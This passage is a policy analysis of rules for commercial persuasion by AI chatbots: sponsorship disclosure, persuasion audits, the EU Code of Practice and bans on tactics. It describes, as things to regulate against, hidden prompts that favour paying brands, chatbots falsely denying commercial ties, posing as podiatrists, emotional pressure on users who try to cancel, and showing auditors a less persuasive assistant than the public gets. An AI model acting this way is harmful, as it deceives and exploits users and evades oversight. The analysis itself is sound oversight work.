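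An ordinary ad label would not reveal the bias in an answer that leaves out a competitor. *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, argues that payment can affect how a chatbot's answer frames a subject or which rivals it omits. Its examples include a drug, a loan and a travel booking. The National Consumers League and the National Association of Consumer Advocates support the bill.

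But the bill doesn't require the company to name the payer. The notice has to identify the nature of the relationship, such as "paid promotion" or "affiliate partnership". The runner can guess who paid if the chatbot praises Brand A, but if a competitor paid to keep Brand A out of the answer, the runner learns only that some arrangement affected it. The bill also may not cover a retailer that steers runners towards its own brand, because it defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of money, data, preferential access or something else of value, and the retailer may have exchanged nothing with anyone. Utah's phrase "business affiliation" would fit that case better.

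In September, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democrats, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford, were introducing a separate Senate bill under which the FTC would enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies. It is unclear from this description whether the bill covers payments for recommendations, so counting it as a rule on commercial ties would be a mistake.

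The best model for naming the payer comes from political advertising. The European Union's regulation 2024/900 requires each political ad to carry a label that names its sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. A notice in or linked to the ad must also identify anyone else who paid, and give the total amounts and the origin of the money. The regulation provides for a public archive of online ads, kept for seven years after they last appear. Vetted researchers, journalists and certain campaign groups can ask advertising firms for the underlying records, normally for free. The regulation has applied in full since October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

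The regulation does not cover commercial advertising, but the same approach would give the runner useful information. They might read that Brand A paid, open the notice, and find that Brand A's parent company also owns the running magazine whose review the chatbot cited. A researcher could search the archive for everything else the corporate group had sponsored.

Archiving a chatbot's ads would be difficult. An archive of ordinary ads works because thousands of people see the same image and text. A chatbot writes a new pitch for each user, and publishing all the pitches would expose private conversations. The archive might have to hold the instructions given to the chatbot instead.

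### What the operator told the chatbot to do

An intent disclosure tells users what a chatbot is trying to get them to do and how its operator told it to do so. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants saw the disclosure on a card before the chat. The card quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its aim.

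Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose regulation 2024/900 as a template for this as well. When a political advertiser uses personal data to decide who sees an ad, the recipient must be able to find out which groups the advertiser targeted, why it chose them and what part AI played. The rules don't require the advertiser to disclose what it told its copywriter. That hardly matters for a poster, because everyone can read the finished text. But a chatbot's text changes from one conversation to the next, so its instructions are the nearest thing to a fixed advertisement that anyone can inspect.

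A regulator could use disclosed instructions immediately. If a shop advertises an assistant that finds "the best shoe for you" while its system prompt puts Brand A first, the advertisement and the prompt together provide most of the evidence for a deception case. The House bill would not automatically produce this evidence. If Brand A had paid for the instruction, the bill would require a notice about the relationship, but the shop could keep the instruction's wording private.

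Shops could reasonably object to publishing whole system prompts, which may contain trade secrets or details that help people break into the system. A law could require shops to disclose only the commercial instructions, but then someone would have to decide which instructions are commercial. For example, "Recommend shoes with a two-year warranty first" favors Brand A if no other brand offers that warranty, even though it looks like sensible advice.

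Disclosing intent can also hurt people with a good case. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments might want to use chatbots to inform the public, and that participants' dislike of the disclosed tactics extended to the campaign behind them. A health service that openly used a chatbot to encourage running might lose some of its audience. Supporters of disclosure can answer that people are entitled to stop listening, but losing them is still a drawback.

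### What the system is optimised for

A company can make its chatbot favour Brand A without instructing it to in the system prompt, so some advocates want to know what the company's systems maximise. The Kids Online Safety Act, a US Senate bill reintroduced in May 2025, is a partial model for such disclosure. As Kopp describes it, the bill would make platforms with opaque ranking systems disclose the quantities their algorithms optimise and the relative importance of each. It covers search rankings, content recommendations and the display of social media posts, but not advertising systems or conversational AI.

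Kopp's study calls on California to extend this duty to all AI systems likely to reach minors, including those that optimise advertising. Kopp also wants companies to disclose the commercial relationships that influence how they train their models. Kopp regards this disclosure as a minimum and expects regulators, researchers and advocates to use the information, since children cannot.

In the commission example, a system that maximises completed purchases would show the well-suited shoe, which the runner was more likely to buy, while one that maximises commission would show the other. A researcher who knew which quantity the provider had chosen would know what bias to look for. The disclosure would have to name something measurable, because a researcher could not learn this from a statement such as "we optimise for relevance".

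Training partnerships are hard to disclose in a notice to users. Suppose a provider fine-tunes its model on a retailer's catalogue as part of a paid deal. Read literally, the House bill could require a notice on every answer the model then gives, even answers unrelated to the retailer. A public register would suit these ties better. Another House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would come close to creating one. According to a summary on Capitol Releases, it would have companies inform consumers and the FTC about a model's training data sources and how they trained it. An entry for the retailer's catalogue would give researchers a lead to investigate, but it would not necessarily reveal that the deal was paid.

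### Problems for the people who write the rules

The House bill would let users ask whether a commercial arrangement affected any response in a conversation, and would forbid companies from instructing a chatbot to deny one. But a model can give a false "no" without any such instruction. If separate ranking software puts Brand A at the top of a list because of a contract and passes only the list to the model, the model has no information about the contract. The answer would have to come from the company's records. The bill would require each company to keep an internal registry of its arrangements, updated in real time, and the application could use it to attach the right notice to each product, whatever the model writes.

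The operator may not know about a commercial tie either. A small shoe shop might rent a model whose maker trained it under a deal with a large retailer. Regulation 2024/900 addresses a similar problem by requiring sponsors and advertising firms to pass the necessary information to the ad's publisher. A chatbot law could require model makers to tell operators such as the shop about these deals.

Sponsored pages on the open web are harder to cover with a disclosure rule. In the EU, the label on a political ad must stay in place when the ad spreads further. A similar rule could require a chatbot that draws on a sponsored shoe review to repeat the "sponsored" label, but this would help only where the review was honestly labelled. Kopp wants the legal definition of "advertisement" to include generative engine optimisation, but a chatbot provider cannot disclose payments between third parties that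 it has no way to discover.

If a provider earns a commission on all ten shoes its chatbot lists, the House bill would put an affiliate notice on all ten. The runner would learn that the provider profits from a sale, but not that it profits more from some shoes than from others. A more useful notice would give the amounts, which in the earlier example were $3.60 for the well-suited shoe and $12 for the less suitable one. Providers would resist this, but a compromise could follow the political-ad rules, which let firms answering a researcher's request give ranges instead of exact sums where they need to protect legitimate commercial interests.

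A voice assistant has no screen to show a label. The House bill would stop companies from reading the notice more quietly or in a different pitch, but timing matters too. If an assistant describes three shoes and then adds that one of them was a paid promotion, the runner may not remember which. It would be better to mention the payment just before describing that shoe. Explaining the shop's instructions and the system's objectives could easily take longer than the recommendation, so the assistant would have to send that explanation to the runner's phone or email.

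**Agents that buy on the user's behalf.** Suppose the runner tells an AI agent to order shoes for flat feet for no more than $150, and the agent replies only that they will arrive on Thursday. The House bill requires notice with or before the relevant content, but the first content the runner sees here is confirmation of the purchase. A law for agents would need to require the notice before the agent spends the money. It could also let the runner set a standing rule, such as "never buy a sponsored product without asking me". For that to work, shops would have to supply disclosures that software can read, as regulation 2024/900 already requires for electronic political ads.

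Every notice about a chatbot's purpose depends on what the company reports, which may be false. A shop could declare that its assistant "helps customers find comfortable shoes" while its system prompt favours Brand A. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Quoting the system prompt would leave less room for evasion than summarising it, although the shop could still move the preference into its ranking software.

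The European rules for political ads make sponsors responsible for the accuracy of what they declare. If a publisher learns that the information is wrong or incomplete and cannot get it corrected promptly, it must withdraw the ad. The House bill relies more on penalties after a violation. The FTC and state attorneys general could sue, and an injured user could claim the greater of their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, with up to three times as much for deliberate breaches. The bill's registry of commercial arrangements would be an obvious document for a court to demand, but it is internal and the bill provides for no routine inspection of it. If a company left Brand A out, outsiders might not notice for years.

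## The case for independent audits of persuasion

Independent persuasion audits would test how strongly a chatbot influences people, and by what means, providing the routine inspection that the House bill lacks. Supporters want these audits because some commercial influence can't be pinned to any single reply and labelled. If a chatbot recommends Brand A to one runner with flat feet, that doesn't prove bias, because the shoe may suit that runner. The bias might appear only over thousands of conversations, for example if Brand A comes first for 60 per cent of runners although its shoes are the best choice for only 25 per cent. Individual runners can't see this pattern because each sees only their own conversation.

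There may be no document to disclose. A model rewarded for sales might learn to bring up injuries whenever a runner hesitates over the price. The company's staff may not know about this behavior, and they can't disclose it until somebody tests for it.

### Who wants audits, and of what

Kopp comes closest to proposing a persuasion audit. Kopp would require independent audits of commercial influence in companies' models, including how paid partnerships and generative engine optimisation affect the answers young people receive. Companies would also have to assess harms before and after release, and monitor which audiences their systems reach. If a system reached a disproportionate number of minors, the company would have to show that it had taken adequate steps to prevent prohibited practices, which would be difficult without test results.

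DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the university SciencesPo, and BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI, three chatbots that people use for companionship. They recommend stronger auditing, reporting and regulatory oversight. They worry mainly about emotional dependence rather than sales, but a chatbot that someone depends on is also well placed to sell them things. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislators, complains in its report *AI Chatbots* (2026) that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing.

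In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) suggests auditing the quality of chatbots' voting advice, along with the companies' internal policies and safeguards. The Dutch data protection authority has already tried something similar. It tested popular chatbots around the 2025 parliamentary election, found that they vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties, and warned voters not to rely on the chatbots.

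The skew might come from limited information about small parties, a bias from training or a payment. An auditor would need the company's instructions and contracts to distinguish between these causes.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the nearest thing to a persuasion audit now in force. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's safety chapter lists four risks that companies must always assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

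The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large numbers of people or those who make high-stakes decisions. It can involve persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. The Code gives particular weight to influence that works over several turns of conversation and that people cannot reasonably detect.

A hidden instruction to favour Brand A can have both of those features, but it would probably still fall outside the Code. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market. A model doesn't need to be advanced to recommend a shoe without disclosing why. A paid preference that reached hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users would be more likely to qualify, especially if the model tailored its pitch to each of them.

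The safety chapter also covers only the makers of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting give OpenAI's o3 as an example in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A sports retailer that rents such a model has no duties under the chapter, even if the retailer wrote the system prompt that favours Brand A.

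A company that signs the Code must test each new model before release, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The company itself writes the criteria for what is acceptable. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions:

- The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be one that the company released before the Code existed.
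- The company searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

The exception for failed searches could matter a good deal for manipulation, because testing for it is a young field.

After release, the company must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules for responsible testing, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are useful to researchers, who might otherwise lose their accounts.

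The public learns much less than the regulator. The Commission's AI Office receives a full report on each model, including the system prompt, test results and random samples of the model's answers. The company only has to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. It may also remove sensitive commercial information. A newspaper might therefore learn from the summary that a company judged the risk of manipulation acceptable, but not how much the model changed people's views. For that, it would depend on an outside evaluator publishing the results, since the Code leaves evaluators in control of publishing their own findings.

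Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, but they must still meet their duties under the AI Act. Those that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

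### How three AI companies treat persuasion

AI companies also write their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and a model's ability to act on its own. In 2024 the company rated the persuasion risk from GPT-4o's text as medium, the second-lowest of four levels.

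Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, describe two persuasion tests that OpenAI used at the time. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to talk another model into donating money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get another model to say a codeword without noticing. A model could do badly at both and still be good at selling products.

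In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead address the risk through measures such as its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

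AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compared company frameworks with the Code. It found that, at the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not address manipulation and no company's framework comprehensively covered all four of the Code's risks.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, so they have to assess manipulation for the advanced models they offer in the EU, even if their own frameworks don't cover it. Meta, which uses conversations with its AI to target ads, refused to sign. But the Code and the companies' frameworks are mainly about large-scale harm, so a model could satisfy all of them and still steer a runner towards a $150 shoe that doesn't fit.

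### How an audit would work

Suppose a regulator orders an audit of a large sports retailer's shopping assistant, whose system prompt favours Brand A. The figures in this example are invented.

The auditor should test the assistant as customers use it, because the same underlying model may behave well in another shop. The auditor lists the retailer's commercial ties and picks some products where a bad choice is expensive, plus a few at random so that the retailer cannot prepare for them.

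The auditor then needs access to several things that outsiders lack:

- the system prompt and a record of past changes to it
- the ranking software, including any weight it gives to commissions
- contracts with brands and other partners
- a sample of real conversations, with names and other identifying details removed
- a copy of the model from before any training on a partner's material

That older copy would help reveal a preference learned in training. It may not exist, and if it does, it may differ in other ways, so auditors would need to interpret the results carefully. The European Commission's Code offers a precedent for access. Under the Code, evaluators should get the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results as appropriate, and at least 20 business days is considered suitable for most evaluations.

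Testing could happen in two rounds. In the first, software simulates thousands of runners with different feet, budgets and worries, a cheap way to find where the assistant favours Brand A. In the second, real people shop with it. The participants should resemble the retailer's customers, with extra people from the groups a sales pitch could hurt most, such as those short of money. Each might have a one-in-twenty chance of receiving the shoe they choose, so that the choice matters to them.

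A good comparison is essential, because any useful adviser changes what people buy. The auditor assigns participants at random either to the live assistant or to the same assistant without the Brand A instruction. For each group, the auditor calculates the sponsored-choice rate, meaning the share of users who end up choosing a sponsored product. Then

effect of the instruction = sponsored-choice rate with it − sponsored-choice rate without it.

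If 42 per cent choose Brand A with the instruction and 24 per cent without it, the effect is 18 percentage points. Comparing the live assistant with a plain list of shoes would mix the effect of the sales pitch with that of ordinary help, such as explaining what arch support does. To test for bias from commissions, the auditor would instead give commissions zero weight in the ranking software for one group.

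The 18-point gain shows that the instruction works, but not whether it harms anyone. An experienced shoe fitter could judge how well each chosen shoe suits its runner, without knowing which assistant the runner used. The auditor could also record what people spent and ask whether they thought the assistant favoured a brand. Someone would also have to read the transcripts, because one assistant might gain 18 points by accurately describing Brand A's arch support and another by claiming to be a podiatrist.

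Setting a pass mark is harder. A limit of zero would forbid any advertising that works. A regulator could compare the assistant with a clearly labelled ad for the same shoe, shown to a third group. If the ad raises Brand A's share by 6 points and the assistant raises it by 18, the retailer gains three times as much from the assistant's advice as from open advertising. The regulator might then fail the assistant, or require the retailer to justify the difference. Some conduct, such as pretending to be a doctor, could be grounds for failure regardless of its measured effect.

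A single persuasion score for all chatbots would not work as a pass mark. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine automated tests on fifteen models, seven different models came first on at least one test. A model can also score low because it refused the task, not because it lacked the ability. A rule would have to specify both the test and the pass mark, and require that the assistant be tested with the instructions it has in actual use.

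If audit results are published, a retailer could use a high persuasion score to attract advertisers, for example by claiming that its assistant raises their sales by 18 points. The published report should therefore show the harm alongside the persuasive effect, including how many runners bought an unsuitable shoe and how much they overspent. It should also name the version tested and explain the method. Most people would never read the report, but Erikson expects journalists to cover relevant findings, as they did with the Dutch regulator's results, and companies to improve to keep their users.

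An audit also goes out of date. The retailer could pass in May and rewrite the system prompt in June. Under the Code, a company must reassess a model before releasing a deliberate change that could undermine its earlier judgement that the risks were acceptable. It must also update its report on its most capable models, normally at least every six months. Shopping assistants may change weekly, so a full trial after every edit would be unrealistic. Auditors could run the cheap software test after each change to the commercial instructions, and the test with real people once a year and before any new advertising format.

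Auditors should also pose as ordinary customers between audits, in case the retailer shows them a less persuasive assistant than the public gets. Volkswagen similarly fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers helped to expose the deception by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

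An auditor whose income depends on the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. This has been a problem in financial auditing for decades. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress responded by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

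The table compares the current rules for auditors of American listed companies with those for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act and for outside evaluators under the Code.

| | American financial audits | Digital Services Act audits | Code of Practice evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | A committee of the company's board | The company | The company |
| Who bears the cost | The company | The company | The company provides access and resources |
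| What the auditor examines | Whether the accounts are fair | Whether the service complies with the Act | What the model can do and how risky it is |
| Limits on conflicts of interest | No consulting of most kinds for the same client; lead partner changes after five years | No related non-audit work for a year before and after; at most ten years in a row; no fee that depends on the result | No financial, operational or management dependence on the company |
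| Who checks the auditor | A dedicated public board inspects audit firms | No dedicated inspectorate | No dedicated inspectorate |
| What the public sees | The auditor's opinion | The report, with confidential parts removed | A summary from the company where the Code requires one, and any findings the evaluators publish |

The Code bans financial dependence but does not say how much money creates it. An evaluator that earns 60 per cent of its income from OpenAI is plainly dependent, but one that earns 5 per cent is harder to judge, especially if it hopes to earn more.

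Digital Services Act audits are also limited as a model for persuasion audits because they lack settled standards. Financial auditors apply accounting standards that their profession has refined over a century, but SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC observe that consistent ways of evaluating different online platforms are still emerging. Without a standard test, a company can choose an auditor whose methods are likely to produce a favorable result.

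Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that instead assigned auditors to some plants at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors in the new system reported far more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Persuasion is harder to measure than pollution, so the checks might work less well on chatbots, but auditors chosen and paid by chatbot companies would have the same conflict of interest.

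A law could copy this arrangement by charging large chatbot companies a levy, having a regulator assign the auditors, and repeating a sample of their tests. Erikson considers several other options. A politically independent agency could oversee the audits, though countries such as Canada lack a suitable one. Until they have one, governments or companies could give universities and civil society groups the money and data to conduct the audits. In the longer term, governments could require companies to hire their own auditors, as the Digital Services Act does. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required independent audits of AI models.

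Auditors with the right expertise may be as scarce as independent ones. JCOTS warns that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical skill to carry out an AI law effectively. A persuasion audit needs people who can run experiments on human subjects, read ranking code and recognise a dishonest sales pitch. If only a few firms can do all of this, they will audit everyone, and a regulator will hesitate to disqualify any of them. A weak audit may then be worse than none, because a retailer can display its certificate to customers who would otherwise have been more careful.

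### Cost and trade secrets

An audit would cost a large company little. Suppose the auditor pays 1,500 participants $10 each, gives away 75 pairs of $120 shoes and spends $160,000 on specialists. The audit would then cost $184,000, or about 0.02 per cent of OpenAI's annual advertising revenue at the August 2026 rate. Auditing twenty product categories would cost less than half of one per cent.

The same $184,000 could ruin a small running shop. A law could exempt chatbots with few users, as the House bill's disclosure rules do for those with fewer than 50,000 a month. However, thousands of small shops can together steer many purchases. Auditing the companies that supply their chatbots would catch preferences built into the shared product, but not the instructions that each shop adds. To check those instructions, a regulator could run cheap software tests on the chatbots of a random sample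 of shops and order a full audit only where the results look suspicious.

Companies have good reasons to keep system prompts and contracts private. Financial auditors handle equally sensitive information under a duty of confidentiality, and the Code requires the same of evaluators who need access to commercial secrets. The public report can include the 18-point effect without the prompt that produced it.

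Customers' privacy is a more serious difficulty. The sampled conversations may mention illnesses, debts or quarrels at home, and removing names does not always hide who is speaking. Auditors could work on the company's own secure computers and take away only totals, but the company would then control the machines and could leave the worst conversations out of the sample. Auditors could guard against that by posing as customers and checking that their own conversations with the assistant appear in the company's logs.

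## The case for banning particular techniques

A label helps only the people who read it, and an audit may find a harmful tactic only after it has been used on thousands of customers. A ban is meant to prevent the tactic from being used at all. Supporters of bans argue that some methods are wrong whatever the product. If a shopping assistant claims to be a podiatrist, it deceives a runner even when the shoe it recommends is excellent, because the runner trusts a qualification it doesn't have. A "Sponsored" label would not fix this, because the runner would learn that the brand paid but might still believe that a podiatrist had approved the shoe.

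A ban also doesn't depend on the user's vigilance. A runner asking about knee pain at midnight, a 14-year-old, or someone who has grown fond of the chatbot may not be thinking about who profits from the answer. Under a disclosure rule, these people have to protect themselves when they are least likely to do it.

Bans can help decent companies too. Suppose a companion chatbot keeps 5 per cent more subscribers by acting heartbroken whenever someone tries to cancel. A company that refuses to use this tactic will lose revenue to rivals that do use it, unless the law bans it for all of them.

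European consumer law has banned particular sales techniques for years. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always illegal, including falsely telling customers that an offer is about to end, telling them that the trader's job or livelihood depends on the sale, and urging children directly in an advertisement to buy the product. A regulator needs to prove only that the trader used the practice, not that anyone bought anything as a result. Measuring how a chatbot's instructions affect sales, by contrast, takes an experiment with a comparison group.

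A list of banned techniques can cover too little or too much. Companies can invent a tactic that isn't on the list. If a rule barred chatbots from ever speaking as doctors, a medical student couldn't practise interviews with a chatbot playing a doctor.

### Posing as a licensed professional

American states have done most of the legislating on chatbots so far. Gluck and Fryc count nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, and twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that several of the twelve forbid providers to program or permit a chatbot to present itself as a mental health professional. At least eight other state laws restrict such claims by mental health chatbots. Colorado's law, which takes effect in 2027, also covers claims to be a health care provider, dietitian or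 attorney.

Colorado's wording comes closest to covering the fake podiatrist, but the runner may still not benefit. All twelve laws except Hawaii's make exceptions for chatbots with business purposes or other narrow functions, so a sports retailer's assistant could easily fall outside them. If it did, the false claim would still be illegal under ordinary consumer law, but the runner couldn't rely on the simpler rule.

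*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law that three advocacy groups published for state legislators, contains a much broader rule. It would forbid any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a chatbot's output comes from a licensed professional, is endorsed by one, or is equivalent to a professional's work. "Letter" presumably refers to qualifications such as "MD" after a name. The rule would cover the chatbot's advertising and interface as well as its answers. The model law would also stop companies from telling users that their chats are confidential, as a conversation with a doctor would be. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of the three groups, more than 70 organisations have endorsed the model law and legislators have introduced it in several states.

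Small differences in wording can determine whether a ban applies. A ban on claiming to be a professional covers "I'm a podiatrist". The model law would also cover "my advice is as good as a podiatrist's". Neither clearly covers "I'm Anna, your foot-care specialist", since anyone can call themselves a foot-care specialist. "Podiatrists recommend Brand A" is a claim about other people, and if it is false, ordinary false-advertising law already applies.

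The ban on claiming equivalence has a drawback, because it also blocks claims that are true and useful. If careful tests showed that a chatbot recognised common foot problems as reliably as podiatrists do, the company couldn't say so, even to people who can't afford a podiatrist and would want to know.

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), in a version from Republican senator Josh Hawley, avoids this problem. It would bar consumer chatbots from representing "directly or indirectly" that they are licensed professionals, whatever the user's age, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. It would still allow truthful comparisons. But it exempts chatbots that can discuss only a narrow subject, so a shoe shop could probably avoid the ban by limiting its assistant to shoes.

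In Europe, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC asked for the planned Digital Fairness Act to ban using AI to impersonate licensed professionals. The European Commission published its proposal for the Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. The Act would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty fairly specific duties on "digital fairness". The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* page presents it together with a directive to simplify consumer rules.

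The existing directive bans misleading consumers about a trader's qualifications, and the proposal would keep the directive's substance. But a regulator using that general rule has to show that the misleading claim was likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Putting professional impersonation on the list of practices that are always illegal would remove that step. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and two colleagues (2026) assessed the proposal on the day it appeared and left open how well it would protect people dealing with AI agents.

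### Emotional pressure

Washington State has one of the most detailed lists of forbidden emotional techniques. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators of companion chatbots will have to take "reasonable measures" to prevent eight "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know that a user is a minor, or when the chatbot is aimed at minors:

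- reminding the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partner
- acting distressed, lonely, guilty or abandoned when the user wants to end the chat, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
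- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the user needs to return often
- asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship"

The last item is the only one that mentions money. It covers a companion that tells a 15-year-old it will forget their friendship unless they buy the premium plan, but not one that befriends the same teenager for a month and then recommends Brand A's running shoes, because the shoes have nothing to do with keeping the friendship going. All eight items concern techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship, so a company that uses an existing relationship to sell something else would break the rule only if it also used one of those techniques. Figueroa's proposal to bar undisclosed promotion from chats that imitate friendship would close this gap.

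A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's consumer-protection law. According to the law firm Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, individuals can sue, so enforcement won't depend entirely on the state.

Oregon bars companion chatbots from producing a message that "simulates emotional distress" when a minor wants to stop talking. Its rules for minors apply if the operator has "reasons to believe" that the user is a minor, whereas Washington's generally apply only if the operator knows, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). California's law, in effect since January 2026, was the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots for minors. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) describes Oregon's and Washington's laws as a next generation that also regulates design and engagement.

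Connecticut's law is the strictest in one respect: as Tobey and colleagues explain, it forbids companies to offer minors a companion at all if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. An operator in Washington can defend itself by showing that it took sensible precautions, whereas one in Connecticut would have to show that it could not reasonably have foreseen the harmful behaviour. This is difficult because a language model can produce almost anything. Some companies may respond by refusing young users altogether.

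In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that covered emotional manipulation of adults as well. The draft applied to AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. It would have forbidden these services to use "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions, and forbidden providers to design for dependence or for control over users' psychology. "Unreasonable decisions" could include purchases, so this wording is more useful against sales tactics than Washington's. But it is also much vaguer and gives officials wide discretion over what counts as unreasonable.

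### Drawing out intimate details

Intimacy probing is harder to ban, because good advisers ask personal questions too. A shoe fitter should ask about old injuries, and a chatbot that couldn't would give worse advice. The reason for asking and the way the answer is used both matter.

The People-First Chatbot Bill therefore lets chatbots ask these questions but restricts how companies use the answers. A company could not process a user's chat to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise, or how to present the ad. It also could not sort users by personality or behaviour beyond what their requests require. If the runner mentions a fear of surgery, the assistant could use that to suggest a softer shoe, but not to choose the scariest version of an ad.

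This would have large effects on existing products. The bill counts everything a user types as part of the chat log, including the latest message. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, so ChatGPT could no longer pick a shoe ad because the user had just asked about shoes. It could still show everyone the same ad. The rule would remove the incentive to draw out secrets, but it would also make ads less relevant and less profitable, and free users might get a worse service. A narrower rule could let companies use the subject of the current question but not anything the user reveals about health, money or feelings.

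### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union already bans some manipulation by AI, for users of every age. Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids companies to market or use an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
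3. Somebody therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

A separate clause forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but again only where significant harm is likely. A company that breaks either rule faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

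A chatbot that poses as a podiatrist to sell a runner a $150 shoe could meet the first three conditions, but probably not the fourth if the runner overpays by only $30. A chatbot that poses as a financial adviser and talks someone behind on the rent into a ruinous loan could meet all four. One could also argue for counting small losses together, because the law mentions harm to a group. Ten million runners who each overpay by $30 lose $300 million in total. It is unclear whether a court would accept that argument.

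SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC criticise Article 5 for defining manipulation poorly and setting a harm threshold that often excludes psychological injury. They want the Act to recognise the damage from dependency and emotional manipulation without requiring physical harm. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines partly do this by counting psychological and financial harm as well as physical harm, but they do not bind courts.

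Article 5 still permits a lot of persuasion. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Commission's guidelines distinguish manipulation from persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. A labelled message about Brand A's arch support would be allowed. A hidden instruction to favour Brand A breaks consumer law if it misleads people, and the company could not then rely on the protection for lawful advertising. A regulator would still need to show significant harm under Article 5.

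The size of the penalty makes Article 5's threshold easier to defend. Without the threshold, a company could be fined 7 per cent of its turnover for one exaggerated product description. It makes sense to reserve Article 5 for serious cases and leave cases like this to consumer law. Consumer law then needs clear rules on chatbots, so the final wording of the Digital Fairness Act is important.

### Systems that learn what moves each user

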